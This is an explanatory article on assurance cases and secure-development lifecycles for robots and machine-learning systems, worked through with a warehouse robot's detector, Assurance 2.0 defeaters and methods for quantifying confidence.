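# Assurance cases and secure-development lifecycles for safety-critical robots and AI-enabled systems

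## Assurance cases, secure-development lifecycles and why machine learning strains them

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. It is called a safety case when the property is safety, and a security case when the property is resistance to attack. British law requires operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms to write safety cases, and the practice has spread to railways, cars, aircraft and medical devices. A secure-development lifecycle is a set of engineering practices, applied from design to retirement, that keeps exploitable flaws out of a product and records the work done to do so. A machine that moves among people needs both, because a programming mistake and an intruder can cause the same injury.

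Assurance cases and secure-development lifecycles developed around software that programmers write to a specification. Many robots and automated vehicles now depend on machine-learning components, which learn their behaviour from data. Programmers do not write the rule that such a component uses to distinguish a person from a pallet, so reviewers cannot read and check it.

A warehouse robot illustrates the difficulty. It carries goods on wheels along aisles where people also walk, and it must not strike anyone at a harmful speed. Its camera feeds a neural network, a program with very many adjustable weights. The developers trained the network on pictures in which people had marked every human figure, adjusting the weights until the output matched the marks. When the network detects a person ahead, ordinary software applies the brakes.

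### The parts of a case and the two notations

Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, require a safety case to contain written evidence and a sound, persuasive argument from that evidence that the system is safe enough for a specific application in a specific environment. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the robot stops within 1.35 metres of detecting a person". Evidence is anything the developers can cite to support the claim, such as a test report, a proof or an inspection record. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and Bishop and Bloomfield allow it to be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. For the robot, a proof that a brake command always follows a detection would be deterministic, while an estimate of how often the detection network misses a person would be probabilistic. The training and experience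 of the staff who labelled images for the network would be qualitative support, since they bear on the claim only indirectly.

Context defines the terms of a claim, such as which robot and building it covers and what speed counts as harmful. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, for instance that people in the aisles walk rather than run. If somebody runs, the argument fails even though every test report in the file is still true.

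Few assurance-case arguments amount to proof. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls their steps inductive, meaning that the evidence strongly justifies the claim but the claim could still be false.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains it. In the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle called a goal holds a claim, a parallelogram called a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a circle called a solution refers to an item of evidence. Ovals marked A or J hold assumptions and justifications, and context has its own symbol. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, while arrows with hollow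 heads attach the context. The rules forbid loops, so no claim may support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond beneath a claim means that its author has not developed that line of argument, so readers can easily see where a case is unfinished.

The consultancy Adelard developed the other common notation, Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE). It has only the three elements in its name, and an author may leave out the argument where the step is obvious to the intended readers. Context goes into the text of the claim. Rushby finds CAE and GSN diagrams similar apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows. The notations differ more in how people use them, since CAE users emphasize a written justification of each step and GSN users emphasize the structure of the whole argument. Rushby criticizes both because some of their symbols lack an exact meaning; in 2015 GSN users were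 still debating what a context node stands for. The SCSC standard includes a warning that putting an argument in a diagram does not make it any truer.

### Origins in reactors, chemical works and oil platforms

Safety cases came out of industries where one accident can kill many people. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces them to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988. Most of the legal history is British, and Wilkinson (2002), an offshore safety official, recounts it in *Safety Cases*. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required operators to obtain a licence before starting a plant, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. At Flixborough, a badly executed process change released several tonnes of cyclohexane, and the explosion killed 28 people on the site.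 A committee of experts then developed a strategy for major hazards. Its ideas influenced the European directive that followed the 1976 disaster at Seveso in Italy, and from 1984 British regulations required manufacturers to write safety reports on their own sites.

The offshore industry came late to safety cases. The Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations of 1992 implemented some of the main recommendations, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a review by Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

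In Wilkinson's account, the operator writes the case and the regulator only challenges it, because whoever creates a risk has to control it and nobody else knows the installation as well. Once the regulator accepts the case, the operator commits an offence by running the facility in any other way. Wilkinson says the main benefit comes from preparing the case. While writing one for a platform from the 1970s, an operator discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. This is an official's anecdote and does not measure how many accidents safety cases prevent, but it is an example of a safety case leading to a design change.

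Safety cases had to cover software once computers began to shut down reactors. Bishop and Bloomfield report that assessing the protection system's software at Darlington in Canada took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it had taken, and that the delay to the start-up cost many millions of dollars. Their method, which came out of a European project on major industrial hazards and a British nuclear research programme, addressed such problems by building the safety case alongside the system, with a subsidiary case for each subsystem. British defence standards adopted some of these ideas. By 2007 the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 required contractors to produce a structured argument, as Menon, Hawkins and colleagues describe in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*.

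### Arguing a case and complying with a standard

The older way to show safety is to follow rules. Wilkinson compares two British examples. Prescriptive regulations from 1965 forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device. The Factories Act 1961 set a goal, requiring only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the employer to work out which parts and how. A safety case belongs with goal-setting rules, because somebody has to explain why the chosen fence is good enough.

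Software standards tend to be prescriptive. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers give each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk reduction it must provide. The level determines which techniques they should apply, such as using a strongly typed programming language, documenting code reviews and testing to a set degree of thoroughness. ISO 26262 takes a similar approach for road vehicles, with levels A to D. *Software Safety Arguments*, which argues for an evidence-based alternative, observes that most standards for safety-critical software tie development processes to levels in this way.

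In Rushby's analysis, a standard of this kind specifies the evidence to produce but omits the argument for why that evidence is enough. DO-178C, the guideline for airliner software, has 71 objectives for the most critical programs and no explicit rationale for them. Its record is nonetheless excellent. When Rushby wrote in 2015, investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements but none to faulty software. Such a record is better evidence than most arguments when a new system resembles its predecessors, but it is much weaker evidence for a new kind of system.

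Neural networks are a new kind of software. The railway software standard EN 50716 does not recommend machine learning at any integrity level. Researchers have analysed ISO 26262 and proposed ways to adapt it for machine learning, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) states that conventional functional-safety standards have failed to address the particular features of such software. The maker of the warehouse robot can therefore follow the rules for the brakes but will find few that fit the detector. An argued case lets the maker give its own reasons for considering the detector safe. The assessor then has to judge those reasons, which is more work than checking off techniques. In practice the two approaches mix. ISO 26262 calls for a safety case, and most safety cases cite compliance with some standard as part of their evidence.

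### The secure-development lifecycle and the adversary

The best-known secure-development lifecycle is Microsoft's. After internet worms spread through the company's products in 2001, Bill Gates sent staff a memo in January 2002 telling them to put security ahead of new features. The Windows teams stopped other work to train developers and review existing code. In 2004 Microsoft made the resulting process, the Security Development Lifecycle, mandatory for products with significant exposure to attack.

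The process begins with training the developers, who then set security requirements. During design, they draw up a threat model, which is a systematic list of who could attack the system, by what routes and with what effect. They follow safe-coding rules during implementation. Testers then try to break the product to verify its security. Release includes a final security review, and a response team patches flaws found afterwards. For the warehouse robot, these stages must cover the training pictures and the network's weights as well as the code, because someone who alters the pictures or weights can change what the robot does.

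Bishop and Bloomfield already listed security from external attack among the attributes that a safety case may need to cover, but security claims need different reasoning from claims about accidents. If low sun through a loading door blinds the camera on one pass in 100,000, an engineer can use that frequency in the argument. An attacker with a bright lamp can produce the same glare at will, so the frequency can't be used to estimate the risk from an attack.

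Backup systems have the same problem. Suppose the network misses a person in one encounter in 1,000 and a separate laser scanner does so in one in 10,000. If the two fail independently, both will miss in about one encounter in 10 million. But an intruder who controls the computer that reads both sensors can switch them off together, and multiplying the two rates then no longer gives the probability that both miss.

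A safety argument tends to hold as long as the machine, its surroundings and its use stay the same, whereas a security argument can become invalid the day somebody publishes a flaw in a software library. Security engineers therefore want to patch quickly, but safety engineers want to retest everything first.

### A case for the warehouse robot

Hawkins builds arguments with a six-step method that Tim Kelly developed at York: state the claim, define its terms, choose a strategy for supporting it, define the terms of the strategy, write the sub-claims that follow, and repeat until evidence can support each claim directly. In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. Context entries identify the pump and define "routine" and "adequately". Three sub-claims support the top claim, each addressing one hazard: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too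 high, and infection.

The robot's top claim can take the same form: *the robot is acceptably safe with respect to striking people while it carries goods in Hall A*. "The robot" means one hardware version with one software release and one set of network weights. "Hall A" stands for the operational design domain (the conditions the robot is designed for), which is a dry, level, lit floor with trained adults on foot. Here, a harmful speed is anything above 0.3 metres per second, and "acceptably safe" means that strikes above that speed happen less often than a rate fixed in advance. The figures in this example are illustrative.

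The developers turn the hazard into a requirement by calculating how far away the network must detect a person. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.4 seconds to react and then decelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared. It covers 0.6 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, a total of 1.35 metres in 1.4 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.24 metres in that time. Together they cover 3.59 metres, so the developers require the network to detect anyone in the robot's path by the time they are 4 metres away. Where shelving hides people until they are closer than that, the robot must slow to 0.3 metres per second. A laser scanner that works without the network also stops the robot for any object within 1.5 metres, which is early enough to avoid a person standing still but too late for one walking towards the robot.

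The strategy is to trace the chain of events from when a person appears to when the robot has stopped, and then ask who could tamper with that chain.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Requirements: detection at 4 metres, prompt braking and crawling at blind corners are enough to prevent harmful strikes | Hazard log; the stopping calculation; measured walking speeds and sight lines in Hall A |
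| 2. Detection: the network detects people in the robot's path by 4 metres, with misses below a set rate | Records of the training data; results on pictures kept out of training, broken down by lighting, clothing and posture; trials in the hall |
| 3. Stopping: after a detection by the network or the scanner, the robot stops within 1.35 metres | Brake tests with full loads and worn tyres; timing analysis; review or proof of the stop logic; tests with deliberate faults |
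| 4. Security: nobody without authority can change the software, weights, sensor data or commands so as to defeat sub-claims 1 to 3 | Threat model; code reviews; signed releases; attack tests; patching records |

Sub-claims 1 and 3 are familiar engineering, and sub-claim 4 rests largely on the records of the secure-development lifecycle. Sub-claim 2 is new, and it means little without the others. For example, whether a detector that misses one person in 1,000 is safe depends on how fast the robot moves and what else would stop it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* reports that AMLAS, a York method for arguing about machine-learning components, likewise treats a safety argument as meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context.

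### The 4+1 principles, and what learning from data does to each

In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly identified five principles common to competing software standards, called "4+1" because the fifth cuts across the other four. They illustrated each with an accident or a real system. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) find gaps under each principle when behaviour is learned from data. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) lists probabilistic behaviour, dependence on data, limited explainability and adaptation as the traits that cause trouble. The warehouse robot's detector can illustrate where each principle comes under strain.

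Principle 1 is that engineers define safety requirements to address the software's contribution to hazards. The requirements have to name specific failures so that testers know what to look for. For example, some infusion pumps suffered from "key bounce", in which the software read one keystroke as several, so an entry of 10 millilitres an hour could become 100. Engineers can write a requirement about repeated keystrokes and test for it, but they can't list all the detector's failures in this way. It may miss a worker who crouches in a dark jacket beside a dark crate, then detect the same worker a second later, upright. Developers choose a neural network because nobody can describe what people look like in every posture and light, and for the same reason nobody can list every way the detector might miss someone.

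The second principle is that engineers must preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it into detail. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. To keep the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying in the air, its designers had the software check whether the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers could deploy only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if the weight condition was met. The aircraft touched down banked, on one main gear, and its wheel slid on the water without spinning up. Neither condition was met, so the software kept the spoilers and reversers from deploying, exactly as specified, and the aircraft ran into an embankment, killing two people.

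In the last stage of this breakdown, the robot's developers replace the detailed specification with a collection of example pictures. The network can learn the requirement to "detect anyone by 4 metres" only as far as those pictures express it. If the photographers visited the hall only in summer, the pictures show nobody in a winter coat, and no document contains the mistake. Training can also lose the intent, because it typically reduces the average error over all the pictures. Unless the developers arrange otherwise, a miss at 15 metres counts as much as a miss at 4 metres.

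Principle 3 is that the software satisfies its requirements. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because a software error shut down the descent engines too early, and the tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. Standards guard against such gaps partly by requiring developers to measure how much of a program their tests run. At the highest level of DO-178C, testers must show that each condition in the code independently affects the outcome of its decision. A neural network's code contains almost no such decisions. It multiplies and adds, so processing a single picture can run nearly every line. The robot's developers could report complete coverage after one test without knowing whether the robot detects people in winter coats. They can offer a miss rate measured on a sample, but it holds only for encounters that resemble the sample.

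Under principle 4, engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not foresee. In 2005, a Boeing 777 out of Perth produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands because of how its software was designed to handle restarts. One accelerometer had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it. But after a restart the software no longer treated that sensor as faulty, and it used the bad data again when the backup also failed. An analyst with the design could have found this flaw by checking what a restart erases. The detector's weights are much harder to analyse like this. Repairs are also harder to contain, because retraining the network on crouching workers changes weights that it also uses to detect everyone else.

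Hawkins and colleagues had found the standards uneven even before machine learning was considered. All of them deal well with satisfying requirements, but they are weaker on preserving intent, and they discuss the analysis of hazards inside the software least of all. The detector therefore depends most on the parts of the method that were already weak.

The cross-cutting principle, 4+1, is that confidence should be proportional to the software's contribution to risk. The 777's primary flight computer had no backup, so its makers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has a computerised protection system and a separate hard-wired one. Because the two fail independently, its engineers could accept somewhat less evidence about the software. The same reasoning applies to the robot's laser scanner when a person is standing in the aisle. When a person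 is walking towards the robot, the scanner acts too late, so safety depends on the network alone. Developers would normally use an integrity level to determine which techniques to apply to such an important function. Those techniques are designed for programs that someone wrote and can read, so the developers have to argue for themselves how much evidence about the network is enough.

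## What makes an assurance argument justify confidence

The warehouse robot's developers support their claim that the requirements are adequate with a hazard log, a stopping calculation and measurements of Hall A. The requirements could fail to protect people even if all of this evidence is accurate. Suppose the robot sometimes reverses out of a loading bay, its camera and laser scanner both face forward, and nobody entered reversing in the log. The developers would have dealt with every hazard they listed, and the robot could still back into someone.

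This is an inductive step in Rushby's sense. *CoDefeater* (2024), which tests whether language models can find weak points in assurance cases, describes such steps as typical. Engineers reason this way because they have to support a claim about everything the machine will do in service with something finite, such as a list of known hazards or a set of tests.

### Deductive steps and side-claims

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby first set out an approach of the same name, which holds safety arguments to a stricter standard. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that when sub-claims only "strongly suggest" a parent claim, either the reasoning is fallacious or a sub-claim is missing, and a safety flaw may lie in the gap. Developers should therefore make each step deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if its supporting statements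 are true. Where they can't, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) tells them to flag the step as inductive and take special care over it.

Developers close a gap in the argument by adding a side-claim, an explicit statement of the condition that makes a step valid. For the robot, the sub-claims are that the requirements deal with each hazard in the log. The side-claim is that the log contains every way the robot can strike a person at a harmful speed, including combinations of hazards. Together, these claims entail that the requirements are adequate. Someone may still doubt that the log is complete, but its completeness is now an explicit claim that the developers have to support, perhaps with records showing that a competent team applied a recognised method of hazard analysis.

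Bloomfield and Rushby also allow only five kinds of step in an argument. Concretion makes a vague claim exact, for example by turning "acceptably safe" into a limit on the rate of harmful strikes. Substitution replaces one claim with another, such as replacing a claim of a low miss rate in the hall with a claim of a low miss rate on test pictures. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, calculation derives a value from other values, and evidence incorporation ties a test or review to the claim it directly supports. The argument has the form of a proof, but its premises are only plausible, so people still have to judge whether to believe them.

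### How much an item of evidence adds

During the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engines, even though the fuselage had more holes, because aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted.

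Bloomfield and Rushby use this story to distinguish a measured claim, which describes the evidence, from a useful claim, which states what the evidence means. For example, "The network missed 2 of 10,000 people in the test pictures" is a measured claim. We need a reason to think that the pictures resemble Hall A before we can infer the useful claim, "The network rarely misses people in Hall A."

High confidence in a useful claim doesn't show that the test earned it, since the assessors may have been confident beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which estimate how strongly evidence *E* supports a claim *C*. One, due to Keynes, compares confidence before and after seeing the evidence:

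log [ P(*C* given *E*) / P(*C*) ]

If an expert moves from 50% to 90%, the measure is 0.26 with logarithms to base 10, which they call "rather lukewarm". Another, due to the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

log [ P(*E* given *C*) / P(*E* given not-*C*) ]

Suppose a reliable detector would pass the robot's picture test 95% of the time, and an unreliable one would pass 50% of the time because the pictures show only summer clothing. Good's measure for a pass is then about 0.28. If the developers add pictures of winter coats and crouching workers, so that an unreliable detector would pass only 5% of the time, the measure rises to about 1.28. A reliable detector is equally likely to pass either test, but passing the harder one is much stronger evidence that the detector is reliable. By similar reasoning, further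 evidence adds most when it is diverse. After many successful tests, another success is expected and adds little, so developers should look for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code.

### Defeaters and defeaters of defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by their target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false, such as a report that the robot struck a mannequin. An undermining defeater gives a reason to doubt the evidence, such as labeling mistakes in the test images. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, such as the fact that the test results, though correct, come from another warehouse.

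*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle defeaters, which are doubts about an assurance case. An engineer attaches a doubt to the case's diagram, perhaps one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", and later sharpens it into a claim supported by its own argument. If that argument succeeds, the developers must change the case, and possibly the machine. If it fails, they keep the refuted defeater as a comment for later reviewers who may have the same worry. They may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt after showing that its risk is negligible, or that the combined risk of several small doubts stays below a limit. For example, ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool might be tolerable when a hundred would not be.

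One way to refute a defeater is to raise a second defeater against it. Suppose a reviewer objects that the robot's hazard log omits reversing. The developers reply that a separate controller limits the reversing speed to 0.2 metres per second, below the harmful speed of 0.3, and support this with tests of the controller. The second defeater has to raise a different point of fact, because merely denying the objection would only reassert the original claim.

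Under Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as unsupported while nobody has investigated a doubt raised against it, called a defeater. Every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim, also counts as unsupported. A confirmed defeater has the same effect, but it doesn't make the top claim false, because the robot may be safe for reasons outside the argument. For example, if the robot needs 1.5 metres to brake instead of 1.35, the developers have lost their argument for safety but have not proved that the robot is dangerous.

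Under Bloomfield and Rushby's stopping rule, developers and assessors end the search when confidence is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement.

### Building the case by elimination

In eliminative argumentation, developers try to refute the claim that the system is unsafe, rather than support the claim that it is safe. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed the method from an idea Francis Bacon published in 1620, that one can establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false.

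Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. The claim is that the light works, and its exact negation is that the light is faulty. A bad bulb, switch or wiring would each make it faulty, so the electrician has to rule out all three. In Assurance 2.0, developers can write such an argument by attaching to a claim its precise negation, called an "exact defeater", and then refuting it.

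Elimination encourages people to look for faults, which helps counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Engineers have applied it to real systems, including the machine-protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. But an eliminative case depends on a complete list of reasons for doubt, just as the robot's positive case depends on a complete hazard log. The electrician can rule out the bulb, the switch and the wiring and still have a dead light if the fuse has blown.

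### Counterexamples to calculated confidence

Even a sound case can rest on stronger or weaker evidence, and many researchers have tried to quantify the difference. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Most used either Bayesian belief networks, which calculate probabilities across a diagram of dependencies, or methods related to Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates disbelief from ignorance. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then altered them. They found implausible results for nine techniques. The other three had no worked example that they could test this way.

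One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples has 21 hazards. When they replaced good evidence about one hazard with strong evidence that it had not been dealt with, the calculated support for "all hazards dealt with" fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the argument was still acceptable under the technique. When they then relabelled nineteen of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the support fell to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence about it had not changed.

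Another technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the analysts were 85% confident that they had found all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the analysts' confidence to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. A third technique rated a hazard log as highly trustworthy even though two incompetent engineers had compiled and checked it, because they had worked independently and their training records were complete.

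Graydon and Holloway object to approving a critical system based on these calculations, because most of the inventors had offered only one plausible example. They don't say that probability theory is wrong. They expected inventors to reply that the counterexamples used unreasonable settings, so they kept to the inventors' own settings wherever possible.

Two of Bloomfield and Rushby's early methods for calculating confidence had a similar problem. One multiplied the confidence in all the sub-claims, and the other added up the doubts. With either, deleting part of an argument raises confidence in the top claim, because fewer doubts remain to count. In October 2024 they called their methods for calculating confidence "fairly weak", and they no longer recommend these two for general use.

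### The method of December 2025

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a five-step method that calculates confidence only after a case has passed the other checks. They intend the number mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where cheaper evidence is enough.

1. Assessors check that the argument is logically sound and that the developers have refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.
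2. They estimate how probable each useful claim is, given the measured claim beneath it, and how probable each assumption is.
3. Wherever several sub-claims support a parent, the assessors decide how the sub-claims remove concerns about it, and they choose a formula to match.
4. They multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim, and by a further factor if the inference itself is uncertain.
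5. They repeat this up the diagram until they reach the top claim.

Sub-claims sometimes provide diverse lines of support for the same conclusion. For example, if testing leaves a 5% doubt that a program is free of unreachable code, and an independent analysis leaves 10%, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. If the assessors are only 90% sure of the side-claim that the two methods are independent and sufficient, confidence drops to about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% that testing alone seemed to give.

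In other cases each sub-claim covers its own share of the risk, and the assessors take a weighted average. If one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30% and everything else for 10%, and confidence in the respective sub-claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%.

Sub-claims can also form a chain in which each depends on the one before. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contains an argument that a company would take a dangerous AI system offline within a week. The company must detect an attack, revise its safety case and then remove the system, and the assessors put the probabilities of these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Because each probability is conditional on the success of the previous step, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply them and get 21.8%. For more complex dependencies, they recommend a Bayesian network built by hand for the specific argument.

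They say the method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples largely because assessors check the logic before calculating confidence. Assessors would not accept a sub-claim as true when the evidence points strongly against it, so they would repair the case first. To account for hazard lists that may be incomplete, the new method multiplies confidence in the other sub-claims by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete. If these are 90% and 85%, the result is 76.5%. With Graydon and Holloway's figure of 0.1% for the list, it would be 0.09%.

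This answers the objection about hazard lists, but the answer about weak sub-claims depends on somebody noticing them. Bloomfield and Rushby set no minimum probability for accepting a sub-claim as true. Suppose nineteen equally important sub-claims stand at 99%, and an assessor accepts a twentieth at 70%. The average is 97.6%, even though the chance that all twenty are true can be no higher than 70%. The formula averages because it measures the share of concerns that the sub-claims remove, not the chance that all of them hold. The older methods would have revealed the problem, since multiplying the probabilities gives 58%, and Bloomfield and Rushby keep those methods as supplementary checks.

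Graydon and Holloway also showed that splitting a claim can inflate average confidence. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the stronger one is split into ten sub-claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived and say that confidence in each smaller piece would be lower. A better answer is to use their own weights. If the ten pieces share the original claim's weight, the result stays at 72.5%. Assessors still have to choose the weights, and different teams may choose differently.

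Graydon and Holloway asked for evidence that assessors get similar results from the same argument, that different acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and that high scores correlate with fewer accidents. The 2025 report gives derivations and worked examples instead. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, a revision submitted in March, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) still recommend the method only as an additional tool, secondary to logic and the search for defeaters.

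### The robot's three sub-claims at 95%

If nobody tampers with the robot, the top claim about it depends on three sub-claims: the requirements are adequate, the network detects people in time, and the robot stops in time. Suppose the assessors are 95% confident in each. These percentages are degrees of belief in the claims, so a 5% doubt about detection doesn't mean the network misses one person in twenty.

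When an argument needs three sub-claims, each with 5% doubt, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Without assuming independence, assessors can add the doubts. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false is then at most 15%, so confidence in the argument is at least 85%. It can't exceed 95%, the confidence in each sub-claim. The answer changes considerably if assessors choose a different relationship between the sub-claims.

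| How the three sub-claims support the parent | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | at least 85% |
| All necessary and independent | product of the confidences | 86% |
| A chain, each figure assuming the earlier sub-claims hold | product of the confidences | 86% |
| Separate shares of the risk | weighted average | 95% |
| Independent lines of support for one conclusion | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.99% |

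The robot's three sub-claims form a chain, so multiplying their 95% figures is correct if each figure already assumes that the earlier sub-claims hold. An assessor who mistook the sub-claims for independent lines of support would report near certainty from the same figures.

Suppose the developers filmed Hall A for one week in July and used the film to measure walking speeds for the requirements and to test the network. If people move and dress differently in winter, both sub-claims may fail together. The effect on the 86% depends on what the assessors had in mind when they wrote down 95%.

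If they had already allowed for the film, 86% is too low. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the film is unrepresentative and both sub-claims fail, and each has a further 1% chance of failing for its own reasons. Each is then about 95% likely to hold, and because the doubts overlap, the probability that all three sub-claims hold is about 89%.

If the assessors overlooked the chance that the film is unrepresentative, 86% is too high, because each of the two 95% figures holds only if the film is representative. A 10% chance that it isn't lowers confidence in each of the two sub-claims to 85.5%, and overall confidence to 0.90 × 0.857, or 77%. That is below the supposed minimum of 85%, which was found by adding the doubts. Adding doubts allows for unknown dependence between sub-claims, but not for wrong inputs such as the two 95% figures.

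The remedy is to state the shared condition once for the whole argument. If the developers wrote it as a side-claim under each sub-claim and multiplied the probabilities as usual, they would count the same 10% doubt twice and get 69%. A Bayesian network avoids the double-counting by representing the film as a single node with arrows to both sub-claims.

Shared causes of error do the most harm when developers rely on diverse evidence. Suppose an image test and a trial in the hall each leave a 5% doubt about detection. If the two are independent, the combined doubt is 0.25%. If both took place in the same week of July, they could miss the same problems, and the combined doubt could be as high as 5%.

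### Alternatives to a single probability

Some researchers want to record ignorance separately from doubt. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which represents an opinion as amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and carries all three through the argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the idea to machines already in use. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such methods plausible for weighing evidence but unsuitable for the reasoning built on it, because there the methods mix whether an argument is sound with how strong it is.

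In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) mark each claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. If the justification for a step in the argument is not clearly true, the claim above it becomes uncertain. They apply this to a neural network that looks for cracks in photographs. The network matched human experts on the same pictures, but experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person. Nobody had settled whether they would, so the claim that the network equals a physical inspection stayed uncertain, however good its test score. The method prevents strong evidence on one point from masking an open question on another. However, it can't show which of two acceptable cases is stronger, and Hafver and colleagues had not yet tried it on real cases.

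### Who judges a doubt, and the doubts nobody had

Under Assurance 2.0, developers look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) and decide how to answer them. Assessors then review the case, may commission independent analyses and may write a "sentencing statement" that justifies the decision to deploy. The first people to judge that a doubt is not credible are therefore usually developers with an interest in selling the machine. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

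Bloomfield and Rushby reply that recording defeaters guards against this bias, because assessors can see which objections the developers considered and how they answered them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt's rationale, underlying assumptions and severity, so that reviewers can audit a decision to dismiss it. Hafver and colleagues give criteria for settling a doubt: the evidence points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source has no conflict of interest, and the methods are recognised or independent experts have approved them. These measures make a bad dismissal easier to find, but two competent assessors can still disagree about what is credible, and measuring how often they do requires experiments with reviewers.

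Doubts that nobody thought of are harder to deal with. In his slides *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby concedes that the realistic test is whether people "cannot imagine" any information that would change their minds. Knowing that no such information exists would take omniscience, so he offers the test as a standard for good justification, not truth. A team can meet it honestly and still be wrong because it overlooked something relevant, such as winter coats.

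Some partial remedies exist. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes workshops for finding defeaters, and other researchers have asked language models to propose them. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers record a general concern that they can't tie to any part of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends a way to investigate new threats after deployment, which matters most for security claims.

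Bloomfield and Rushby also estimate the risk of being wrong. If *p* is confidence in the case, the overall risk is

*p* × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a robot would cause one harmful strike in 1,000 years if its assurance case is right, and one in 10 years if it is wrong. At 86% confidence that the case is right, the overall rate is about one strike in 67 years, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the case is wrong. This calculation shows how much a modest doubt can matter, but it requires an estimate of the risk from a mistake that nobody has identified.

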